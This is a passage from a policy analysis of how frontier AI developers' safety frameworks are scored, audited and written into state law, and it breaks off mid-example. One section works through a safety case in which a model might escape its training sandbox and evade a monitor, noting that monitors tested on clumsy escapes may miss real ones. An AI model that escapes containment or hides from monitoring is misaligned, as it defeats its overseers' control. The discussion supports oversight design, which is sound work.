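The gap is largest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries and need no new science. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

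The scores measure which commitments a framework contains, not how good those commitments are or whether the company keeps them, and a score of 34 per cent doesn't directly measure the chance of a disaster. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But because they published their reasoning, a company that thinks it deserved a higher score can point to the sentence it thinks they misread.

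The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of them. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade each company from A to F in six areas.

Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Anthropic therefore stayed in first place after dropping its pledge. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that reviewers spoke of a "moving goalpost".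 It urges Anthropic to reinstate its pledge.

The grades in this index depend largely on the judgement of the seven reviewers. Each could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute publishes only the average grades, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C+ or some gave an A and others a D. The institute also chose the indicators, one of which is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Someone who disagrees with that statement could reasonably grade some companies differently.

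### The case for imperfect criteria

A self-written rule can still make a company do demanding work, though perhaps not the most useful work. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's third safety level with a concerted security effort across the company, especially to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy out a model. He thinks these limits were a reasonable use of effort, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements as a result. People also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled insiders. If it didn't, he believes Anthropic would probably have met it without the new limits.

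After Anthropic published a report on its third level of safeguards, staff who wanted to change its jailbreak filters were often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky considers this pressure useful because it discourages, but doesn't forbid, changes that increase risk.

Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, shortly before he joined Anthropic full-time, that weak early criteria are a reasonable way to get better ones. Risk assessors at a nuclear plant can concentrate on damage to the reactor core, and regulators judge a new drug by predefined effects on health. AI developers face a much wider range of dangers from systems that don't exist yet, so they have no accident statistics or proven safety programmes to learn from. Building that knowledge could take decades.

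Karnofsky therefore recommended that companies treat their safety rules as they treat their products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. He thought critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

The comparison with products is only partly convincing. Customers complain or leave when a product is bad, but perhaps nobody inside a company notices that a safety rule is too lax until there is an accident. If a rule is too strict, the employees who have to follow it complain every day, so a company that learns mainly from its own experience will tend to loosen its rules. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that companies had weakened without a clear justification, and note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat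 when a company doesn't explain its changes. Some revisions broaden the rules, though. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, which the Future of Life Institute counts as progress.

Strict audits could also discourage companies from making promises. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat every later loosening as dishonourable. A company that expects an auditor to count each missed target against it has a similar reason to set fewer targets. California already requires the largest developers to publish a framework, but they can still publish a weaker one.

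Compliance audits are also most likely to find violations at companies that make precise promises. Because xAI published its 50 per cent limit, the Midas Project could show that a model with a score of 71.9 had exceeded it. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty "appropriately low", nobody could have shown that the same model broke the company's rule.

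## Reviewing the criteria and letting other bodies write them

A developer that promises to keep dishonesty "appropriately low" could pass a compliance review every year without its models becoming any more honest. To find out whether the promise protects anyone, a reviewer has to assess the promise itself, using a standard other than the developer's own framework.

### Where an adequacy review gets its yardstick

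A reviewer can compare the framework with good practice elsewhere, as Stelling and colleagues did with their 65 criteria. The comparison shows which practices the framework lacks, but not how much danger remains, because a company could have an excellent risk committee that still approves an unsafe threshold.

Minimum standards set by a public authority would be firmer. ARI (2026), an advocacy group's blueprint for federal AI policy, proposes that the government hold every covered developer's published framework to such standards. The reviewer would compare the developer's text with the minimum, as a food inspector compares a kitchen's own 8°C limit for chilled food with the food code's 5°C limit.

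The most direct standard is a limit on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a single incident with more than 50 deaths, but OpenAI gives no probability at which that risk becomes unacceptable. If it did, a reviewer could at least ask whether OpenAI's safeguards keep the risk below that limit.

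Choosing the risk limit is partly a moral decision. A limit of 1 in 5,000 may be reasonable for a chemical plant whose neighbours can see it and complain to the council. People who never use an AI model might reasonably want a stricter limit, while someone hoping AI will help develop a cancer drug might accept a looser one. An adequacy reviewer has to decide how much risk is acceptable or adopt someone else's answer. A compliance reviewer doesn't, because whether a safety review took place before a release doesn't depend on how much risk anyone accepts.

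### How to examine a safety case

In many dangerous industries, the company that runs a system has to write down why it believes the system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with not posing unacceptable risk, so nobody can judge a safety case without a limit on acceptable risk.

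Suppose a developer claims that a model in training will not reach the internet unnoticed. The developer supports this with two smaller claims, that the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) almost always contains the model and that a monitor almost always raises the alarm if the model gets out. The developer lists its evidence under each claim.

The reviewer starts with the main claim and asks what it leaves out. The claim here doesn't cover a model whose escape is noticed an hour later, when it may already have broken into another company. Next, the reviewer asks whether the main claim would follow if the smaller claims were true, and only then whether the evidence supports them. The evidence comes last because even perfect test results are little help if they support the wrong claim, though there is so much evidence that it's tempting to start there.

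Say the tests show that the sandbox fails in 1 training run in 100, and that the monitor misses 1 escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per run.

But a model clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be unusually good at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the real escapes, the chance of an undetected escape is 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher. The developer could measure both failure rates honestly and still get the answer badly wrong if it tested the monitor on clumsier escapes.

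Even with the correct figure, whether the developer passes depends on the limit. If the limit is 1 unnoticed escape in 1,000 runs, the developer passes on the first calculation and fails on the second. With a limit of 1 in 100 it passes on both, and with a limit of 1 in 100,000 it fails on both.

A safety case can also go wrong because its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a recently completed safety case, with an outside firm as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had left many hazards open or unclassified. An adequacy reviewer should therefore look for reasons the argument might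 be false, and explicitly assign someone to attack it.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

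This moves the argument to a stage before release. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, happened at that stage. The September guidelines cover only training, not deployment inside or outside the company, so a safety case based on them would need a second one for the finished model.

The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* recommend that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks and use models from the training run to attack their own sandboxes. Developers should also keep uneditable records of what agents did. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it leads to harm.

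A compliance reviewer could check most of this list, for example by trying to edit a stored record. An adequacy reviewer would also have to judge whether the criteria are strict enough for the harm at stake. OpenAI recommends monitoring with "high recall", meaning that it catches a large share of bad actions. Catching 99 in 100 may be enough when the worst action is deleting a test file, but far too few when it is copying the model to a stranger's server.

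Seven weeks later, in its account of managing frontier risk, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It also described training frontier models without live internet access and using several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. A reviewer of such an argument should ask whether the layers can fail together. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, which provides better evidence than testing each layer separately with easy cases.

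At every stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model. Only OpenAI's own bodies review these decisions, so the process resembles the internal layers of the White House accord. An outside reviewer would need the safety case, staff's objections to it, and a number that defines "sufficient", or at least a fuller description of it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since proposed that all developers share common limits on capability, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Developers would not cross these limits until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were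 choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

An auditor could calculate perplexity from a test text, so it is far easier to check than "sufficient". The developers would have to agree on the text, and on a correction for the different ways their models divide words into pieces. A harder problem is that perplexity measures a model's general capability, while the danger also depends on its tools, its safeguards and how it tends to behave. By keeping everybody below a certain capability, the limit would postpone the argument about acceptable risk until someone had to decide whether the milestone was good enough to go further.

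### Controls on amendment

An adequacy review is out of date as soon as the developer changes the criteria it covered. Auditors cannot prevent such changes, but they can make it much harder for a developer to make them quietly.

The developer should hand over a dated copy of its criteria, including internal cut-offs, before it starts testing a model. That copy governs the decision about that model. The developer may tighten a rule at any time, but a looser version applies only to models whose testing has not begun. This would prevent the developer from raising its cut-off after seeing a model's score. In a genuine emergency, the board can approve an exception and the auditor can report it.

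The developer should also give a reason for each loosening. An auditor can identify loosenings by looking for conduct that would have been a deviation under the old text but isn't under the new one. Any such conduct means the rule has been loosened, whatever the developer calls the change. Some revisions loosen one case and tighten another, and the auditor should list both. Anthropic's version 3.0, for example, dropped a pledge to pause and added regular Risk Reports.

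OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it will update the document as its processes and legal requirements change. A change in the law is a good reason to revise a rule, but a change in the company's processes may not be. If staff had stopped following a rule, the company could rewrite it to match what they do.

Accountants have a procedure for this problem. Under International Accounting Standard 8, a company that chooses a new accounting policy has to explain why the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. It also has to recalculate its figures for earlier years under the new policy where practicable, so that investors can compare results across years.

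An AI auditor could report year-on-year changes in the same way. Suppose the invented developer that reviewed 36 of its 40 releases then exempts filter changes made for a single customer, which account for 10 of the next year's 40 releases. Four releases again go out without a review, and three of them are exempt filter changes. The developer has reviewed 29 of the 30 releases that count under the new rule, or 97 per cent. Under the old rule, it has still reviewed 36 of 40, or 90 per cent. A reader who saw only the headline figures, 90 per cent in the first year and 97 per cent in the second, would think that the staff had become more careful.

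The exemption may be sensible, since reviewing a small filter change can waste a day. In a compliance review, the auditor doesn't need to decide whether it is, and can publish both figures next to the developer's reason for the exemption.

### The industry's planned standards body

Under all these controls, the developer still writes the criteria. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving that job to a new organisation. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body that the US government would back and AI companies would fund, with a board made up mostly of independent technical experts. It would test frontier models for deception and for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, compared with the four working days SecureBio had with Astra. Once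 the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with the direction but had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. According to Lawfare, Bloomberg soon afterwards reported a related plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It was for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

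The government then dropped out of the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that the three companies had wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

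By late September, the companies tentatively planned to call the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to run it without government oversight. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, says, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan adds that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had set out what enforcement powers it would have.

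As far as public reports show, the three companies had not launched their joint plan by early December 2026. The White House accord may now serve some of the same purpose, because its six signatories also agreed to meet and establish standards. They include Meta, which wasn't part of the earlier plan. But the accord calls for minimum internal standards from each company by the end of January, and if the signatories write these separately, they will make no progress toward a common standard.

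Antitrust law is another obstacle because it forbids certain agreements between competitors. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* mentions a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. A shared rule that delayed dangerous models could look much like such an agreement. The newsletter suggests that the accord's provision for regular meetings might serve as permission to cooperate on safety, but a voluntary one-page document seems a weak legal defence.

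### The comparison with FINRA

Hassabis and his supporters model the planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a similar "frontier AI regulatory organization" and notes that FINRA operates under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without that oversight, the body would be funded in the same way as FINRA but would lack most of what makes brokers obey FINRA.

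Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm can't simply keep selling shares. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes, which gives outsiders a chance to object, and brokers can appeal punishments to the SEC. No reported part of the September plan would stop an AI developer from leaving after a bad result, or require a Chinese competitor such as DeepSeek to join.

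Government oversight of a self-regulatory body doesn't ensure that either one will detect misconduct. Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme while his brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor. The SEC, which oversees FINRA, had the authority to act but also missed the fraud.

Google also cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, whose history is more encouraging for people who want to start with voluntary standards. Utilities founded its predecessor in 1968, after a large blackout, and for decades its standards had no legal force. In August 2003, another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada, and investigators found that some of the companies involved had violated the voluntary standards. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005, with approval by a federal regulator, but only after this second blackout and 37 years after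 the predecessor was founded. The voluntary rules were still useful because they gave lawmakers something to build on.

Adopting FINRA's structure might not replace developers' own criteria either. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares company proposals, including one from Google in which annual auditors would initially focus on whether a developer had followed its own stated process. A FINRA for AI could therefore spend its early years on compliance reviews.

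### Private verifiers in California

Another design lets several private organisations write the criteria while the state decides which of them are fit to do so. California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed this in SB 813, a bill he introduced in 2025. Under the bill's early version, the state's attorney general would designate the private bodies, which later versions called independent verification organisations. Each applicant would submit a plan explaining how it would judge whether a developer had reduced serious risks, and what it would do if the developer had not.

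Certification was voluntary, and the incentive to seek it was legal protection. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the developer could use the certificate in its defence. The developer would lose that advantage if a verifier withdrew the certificate, and the attorney general could withdraw a verifier's designation.

This gives a voluntary scheme a real penalty for failure without a government agency having to write the technical rules. It also lets developers seek out lenient criteria. Suppose one verifier requires a filter to stop 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests and another requires 95 per cent. A developer that gets the same protection from either has good reason to choose the second, and verifiers that depend on fees have reason to loosen their criteria to attract developers. The state then has to identify lax verifiers by reviewing whether their criteria are adequate,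 which requires the expertise that private verifiers were supposed to provide.

How well the scheme protects the public also depends on the legal benefit a certificate gives developers. A certificate that blocked most lawsuits would attract developers but leave injured people worse off if the verifier was wrong. One that counted only as evidence of care would be safer for the public, though fewer developers might seek it. The bill changed considerably between drafts, so a developer should check the liability clause in the latest text before paying for a certificate.

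The 2025 version of AB 1405, a separate California bill, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. The agency would publish a register and let people report misconduct. This would partly address the complaint that anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. But a registered auditor can still faithfully apply a lax criterion, so a register works best alongside a rule about who writes the criteria.

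California is still considering new forms of outside supervision. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

Companies can already buy an audit against criteria they did not write. AIUC-1, for example, is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is the accountants' partner in their joint offering with SOC 2. It covers areas such as security, reliability and the protection of customers' data.

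The joint offering's quarterly tests address a weakness of annual audits, since a developer may replace a model several times in a year. AIUC also works on insurance for AI agents. An insurer has an unusual reason to keep its criteria strict, because it may have to pay if certified agents cause expensive accidents. This incentive is strongest for frequent, moderate losses, such as refunds an agent gives away by mistake. It is much weaker for an epidemic, because no ordinary policy would cover the damage and the insurer can't lose more than it owns.

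A company that sells customer service agents has a reason to pay for the certificate, because large customers ask for proof of security. A frontier developer could also obtain one for an agent, but the public would learn little from it about whether the developer should have trained the underlying model.

| Scheme | Who writes the criteria | Who pays | Who can leave | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
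| Planned Standards Authority | A body founded by three developers | Mostly the industry, on Hassabis's proposal | Apparently any member | Not set out |
| FINRA | FINRA, with SEC approval of most changes | Member brokers | Only firms willing to give up most public business | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| SB 813, early form | State-designated private verifiers | Presumably developers, through fees | Any developer | Loss of the certificate and its legal benefit |
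| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | AIUC and the AICPA | The company seeking the report | Any company | No certificate, or a report listing the failures |

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht (2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*) that outside testers alone can't change what companies do. She wants mandatory repairs and clear responsibilities so that the checks don't become a "checkbox exercise".

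### Rules against rivals

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted that AI needs guardrails but said people disagree about who should write the rules, who should have a say in them and whose interests they serve.

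A rule can favour some developers over others without naming them. If every assessment costs $5 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01 per cent of its revenue on each one, while a developer with $200 million spends 2.5 per cent. A standard that requires developers to monitor all use of their models favours companies that keep their models on their own servers, because a company that lets people download its model can't comply. If the standard instead set a limit on the risk of misuse, that company could at least argue that it had achieved the same safety in another way.

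Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the market research firm PitchBook, raised the same worry in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, where he said the large companies were building a "moat" and using safety as the reason. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports a similar warning from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law.

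Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this problem by exempting start-ups and academic systems and by having independent experts outnumber industry representatives on the board. But the exemption would protect small companies only while the definition of a frontier model excludes their models, and the body's founders would have a large say in that definition. The exemption also wouldn't help a mid-sized company trying to catch up.

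Cohere has its own interest here. Its framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined, so the company would probably have the most to change. Gomez may still be right about the incentives. A good test for each proposed rule would be whether it reduces a stated risk, and whether a smaller company could meet it by a cheaper method that works equally well.

### The lowest common standard

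A voluntary body could also end up with weak rules for everyone. Suppose the strictest rules that five developers would accept require filters to stop at least 99.9, 99, 97, 95 and 80 per cent of dangerous requests, respectively. If the body needs all five and any of them can leave, it can't require more than 80 per cent. It could set the minimum at 97 per cent and lose two members, but those are the members whose models most need a stricter rule.

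A limit of 80 per cent would still help if some company would otherwise settle for 60, and the other four could still do better. It would do harm if they treated it as a target. A company that now stops 99.9 per cent might find it harder to justify the extra cost to shareholders when 80 is enough for a certificate.

A common standard could improve on current practice. On Stelling and colleagues' criteria, a framework that copied the best existing practice throughout would score nearly three times the median. Such a standard would contain only commitments that some company had already made, so members could hardly call it impossible, though they could still call it too expensive and leave.

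CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who drew the opposite conclusion and called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Companies can't threaten to withdraw from binding rules, at least in the countries that adopt them, but they can still lobby to weaken the rules before they pass.

### Speed and expertise

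The developers' best answer to their critics is that few outsiders know enough to write good tests, and that slow institutions would write tests for models that are already outdated. Hassabis argued that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract world-class staff and run large-scale tests. The federal testing centre's situation gives this some support. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year and says it has no permanent head.

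There is also a case for limiting politicians' influence over the criteria and audits. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. If a president could relax a test for a friendly company, others would have little reason to rely on it.

The speed of AI development also makes self-regulation more dangerous. David Robinson, who recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". He called self-policing "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). If a body without enforcement powers finds a serious fault, the developer could release two more models while disputing the finding.

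Expertise is a good reason to let developers' staff propose tests and point out bad ones. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide how many deaths would be an acceptable risk, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on what risks other people should have to accept. A standards body could let its technical staff replace an outdated hacking test within days, but require a public explanation for any change that allowed more risk, and approval from people who don't work for or own shares in a developer.

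## Laws that hold developers to the criteria they write

Three American states passed laws that bind developers to their own safety frameworks while the developers' joint standards body was still a plan. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three use the same core template. Illinois added a yearly outside audit.

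### The shared design

Each law places its main duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and if the incident involves the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same casualty and damage figures.

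AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in a database of AI legislation, lists ten topics that the framework must cover:

1. how the developer incorporates national, international and industry standards
2. the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. the safeguards it applies when a model may be dangerous
4. how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
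5. its use of outside assessors
6. how and when it updates the framework
7. the security of unreleased model weights
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
9. the internal governance that ensures staff follow these processes
10. risks from its own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight.

The developer decides what to say about each topic. A company that sets its threshold at a model that can design a new plague unaided covers the topic of thresholds as fully as one that sets it much lower. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. On that reading, a developer could apparently cover the topic of outside assessors by writing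 that it doesn't use any.

Once the developer has published its framework, the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own rules. The attorney general can also sue over a materially false or misleading statement about whether the developer follows the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. American privacy law has long worked in a similar way. A website that sells its customers' addresses runs a much greater legal risk if it promised never to sell them than if it reserved the right to.

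| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
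| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies, and 0.002 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. Bad publicity after a lawsuit could easily cost a large developer more than the fine.

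All three laws require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. None sets a test for the justification. A developer might loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule the next day and publish the change on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the old published version still applied when the model was released, but the laws don't settle the question.

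Developers may also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. Large developers must also send a state agency confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

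New York's law leaves the most room for later additions. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended version gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. For example, the amended text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows an office in that department to consider requiring developers to publish or report more.

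### The Illinois audit duty

Legislators had tried to require outside audits before. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire auditors and created a state board to set auditing standards. An early version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns. New York's legislators also dropped the audits in earlier drafts of their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

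The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act doesn't specify what period the audit covers or when the auditor must finish, so the public may not see the first report until 2029. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement takes effect.

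The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that had hired such specialists could qualify. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't name any. American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, which offer little help with testing a jailbreak filter.

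Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The first rule clearly excludes an auditor who owns shares in the developer. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the rule excludes a firm such as Accenture, which makes money by helping clients use Anthropic's models. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and the Act doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design.

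The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, restrict copying and note-taking, and insist on confidentiality. The Act doesn't mention interviews, although an auditor could hardly assess a company's internal controls without talking to the people who operate them.

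The auditor then writes a report that must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the explanation and rationale for them, and recommendations for ensuring compliance in future
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to be responsible and given them the power to act
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing such conflicts
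- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy with appropriate redactions. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, but the attorney general would need some other legal power to see what the developer removed. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

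A developer that fails to have the audit done or to publish the required documents faces the same penalties as one that breaks its framework. A bad report is not itself a violation, and the Act contains no penalty for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. But if the auditor finds that the developer broke its framework, the attorney general can use that finding against the developer, which may have paid for the audit. If the developer uses the same framework in all three states, the finding could also help the attorneys general of California and New York. A single first breach could then, in principle, cost the developer up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total.

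### What the auditor has to test

Lawyers disagree about what an Illinois audit covers. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also refers to compliance with the law. Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe an audit of only the framework requirements. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* describes auditors who ensure compliance with the framework itself.

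The Act calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. The opening sentence of Section 10 requires the developer to describe in its framework how it approaches the ten topics, and to comply with that framework. The auditor must therefore check both whether the framework covers the ten topics and whether the developer followed it.

The audit also covers Section 10's duties to review the framework, publish changes, report on new models, send summaries of internal risks to the state, avoid misleading statements and justify redactions. It doesn't have to cover the 72-hour rule for reporting incidents, the protections for whistleblowers or the yearly disclosure statement, because those are in other sections.

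A developer that takes ten days to report a critical safety incident has broken the Act, but its auditor doesn't have to look into the delay. If the developer had also promised in its framework to report incidents within 72 hours, the delay would be a deviation from the framework, and the auditor would have to consider it. One clause supports a wider reading of the audit duty. To replace the Illinois rules, a federal standard must require audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment, equivalent to those "required by this Act". The clause that creates the audit duty is more specific, but a cautious developer would probably ask its auditor to check incident reporting too.

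The Act is less clear about how much of a developer's internal rulebook the audit covers. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's unpublished cut-offs for test scores could fit that definition, and the auditor would then have to check whether OpenAI followed them. But OpenAI could argue that its framework is the document it publishes and that the cut-offs are only working notes. The auditor could probably see the cut-offs either way, because they are reasonably necessary for judging whether the company followed its published process.

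Accounts of the dates also differ. CBS News reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Wilson Sonsini explain that the 2028 date applies to the framework and audit duties, while most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July as the signing date. Other firms give 6 July, a Monday, and the Daily Herald also reported that the Act was signed on a Monday. Levi and colleagues write that New York counts a risk as catastrophic only if it threatens 100 people. That was the figure in the original bill, but the amended law lowered it to 50.

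### A strict developer and a lax one

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have frameworks that each cover all ten topics. Alder promises that its filter will stop at least 99.9 per cent of dangerous biology requests, and that it will take the model offline if the filter stops fewer. Birch promises to stop at least 95 per cent.

In 2029, an update damages Alder's filter, which stops only 99 per cent of dangerous requests for ten days. Staff notice on the first day, but a manager keeps the model online. Birch's filter stops exactly 95 per cent all year. If each company receives 1,000 dangerous requests a day, the numbers that get through are:

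Alder: (355 × 1) + (10 × 10) = 455

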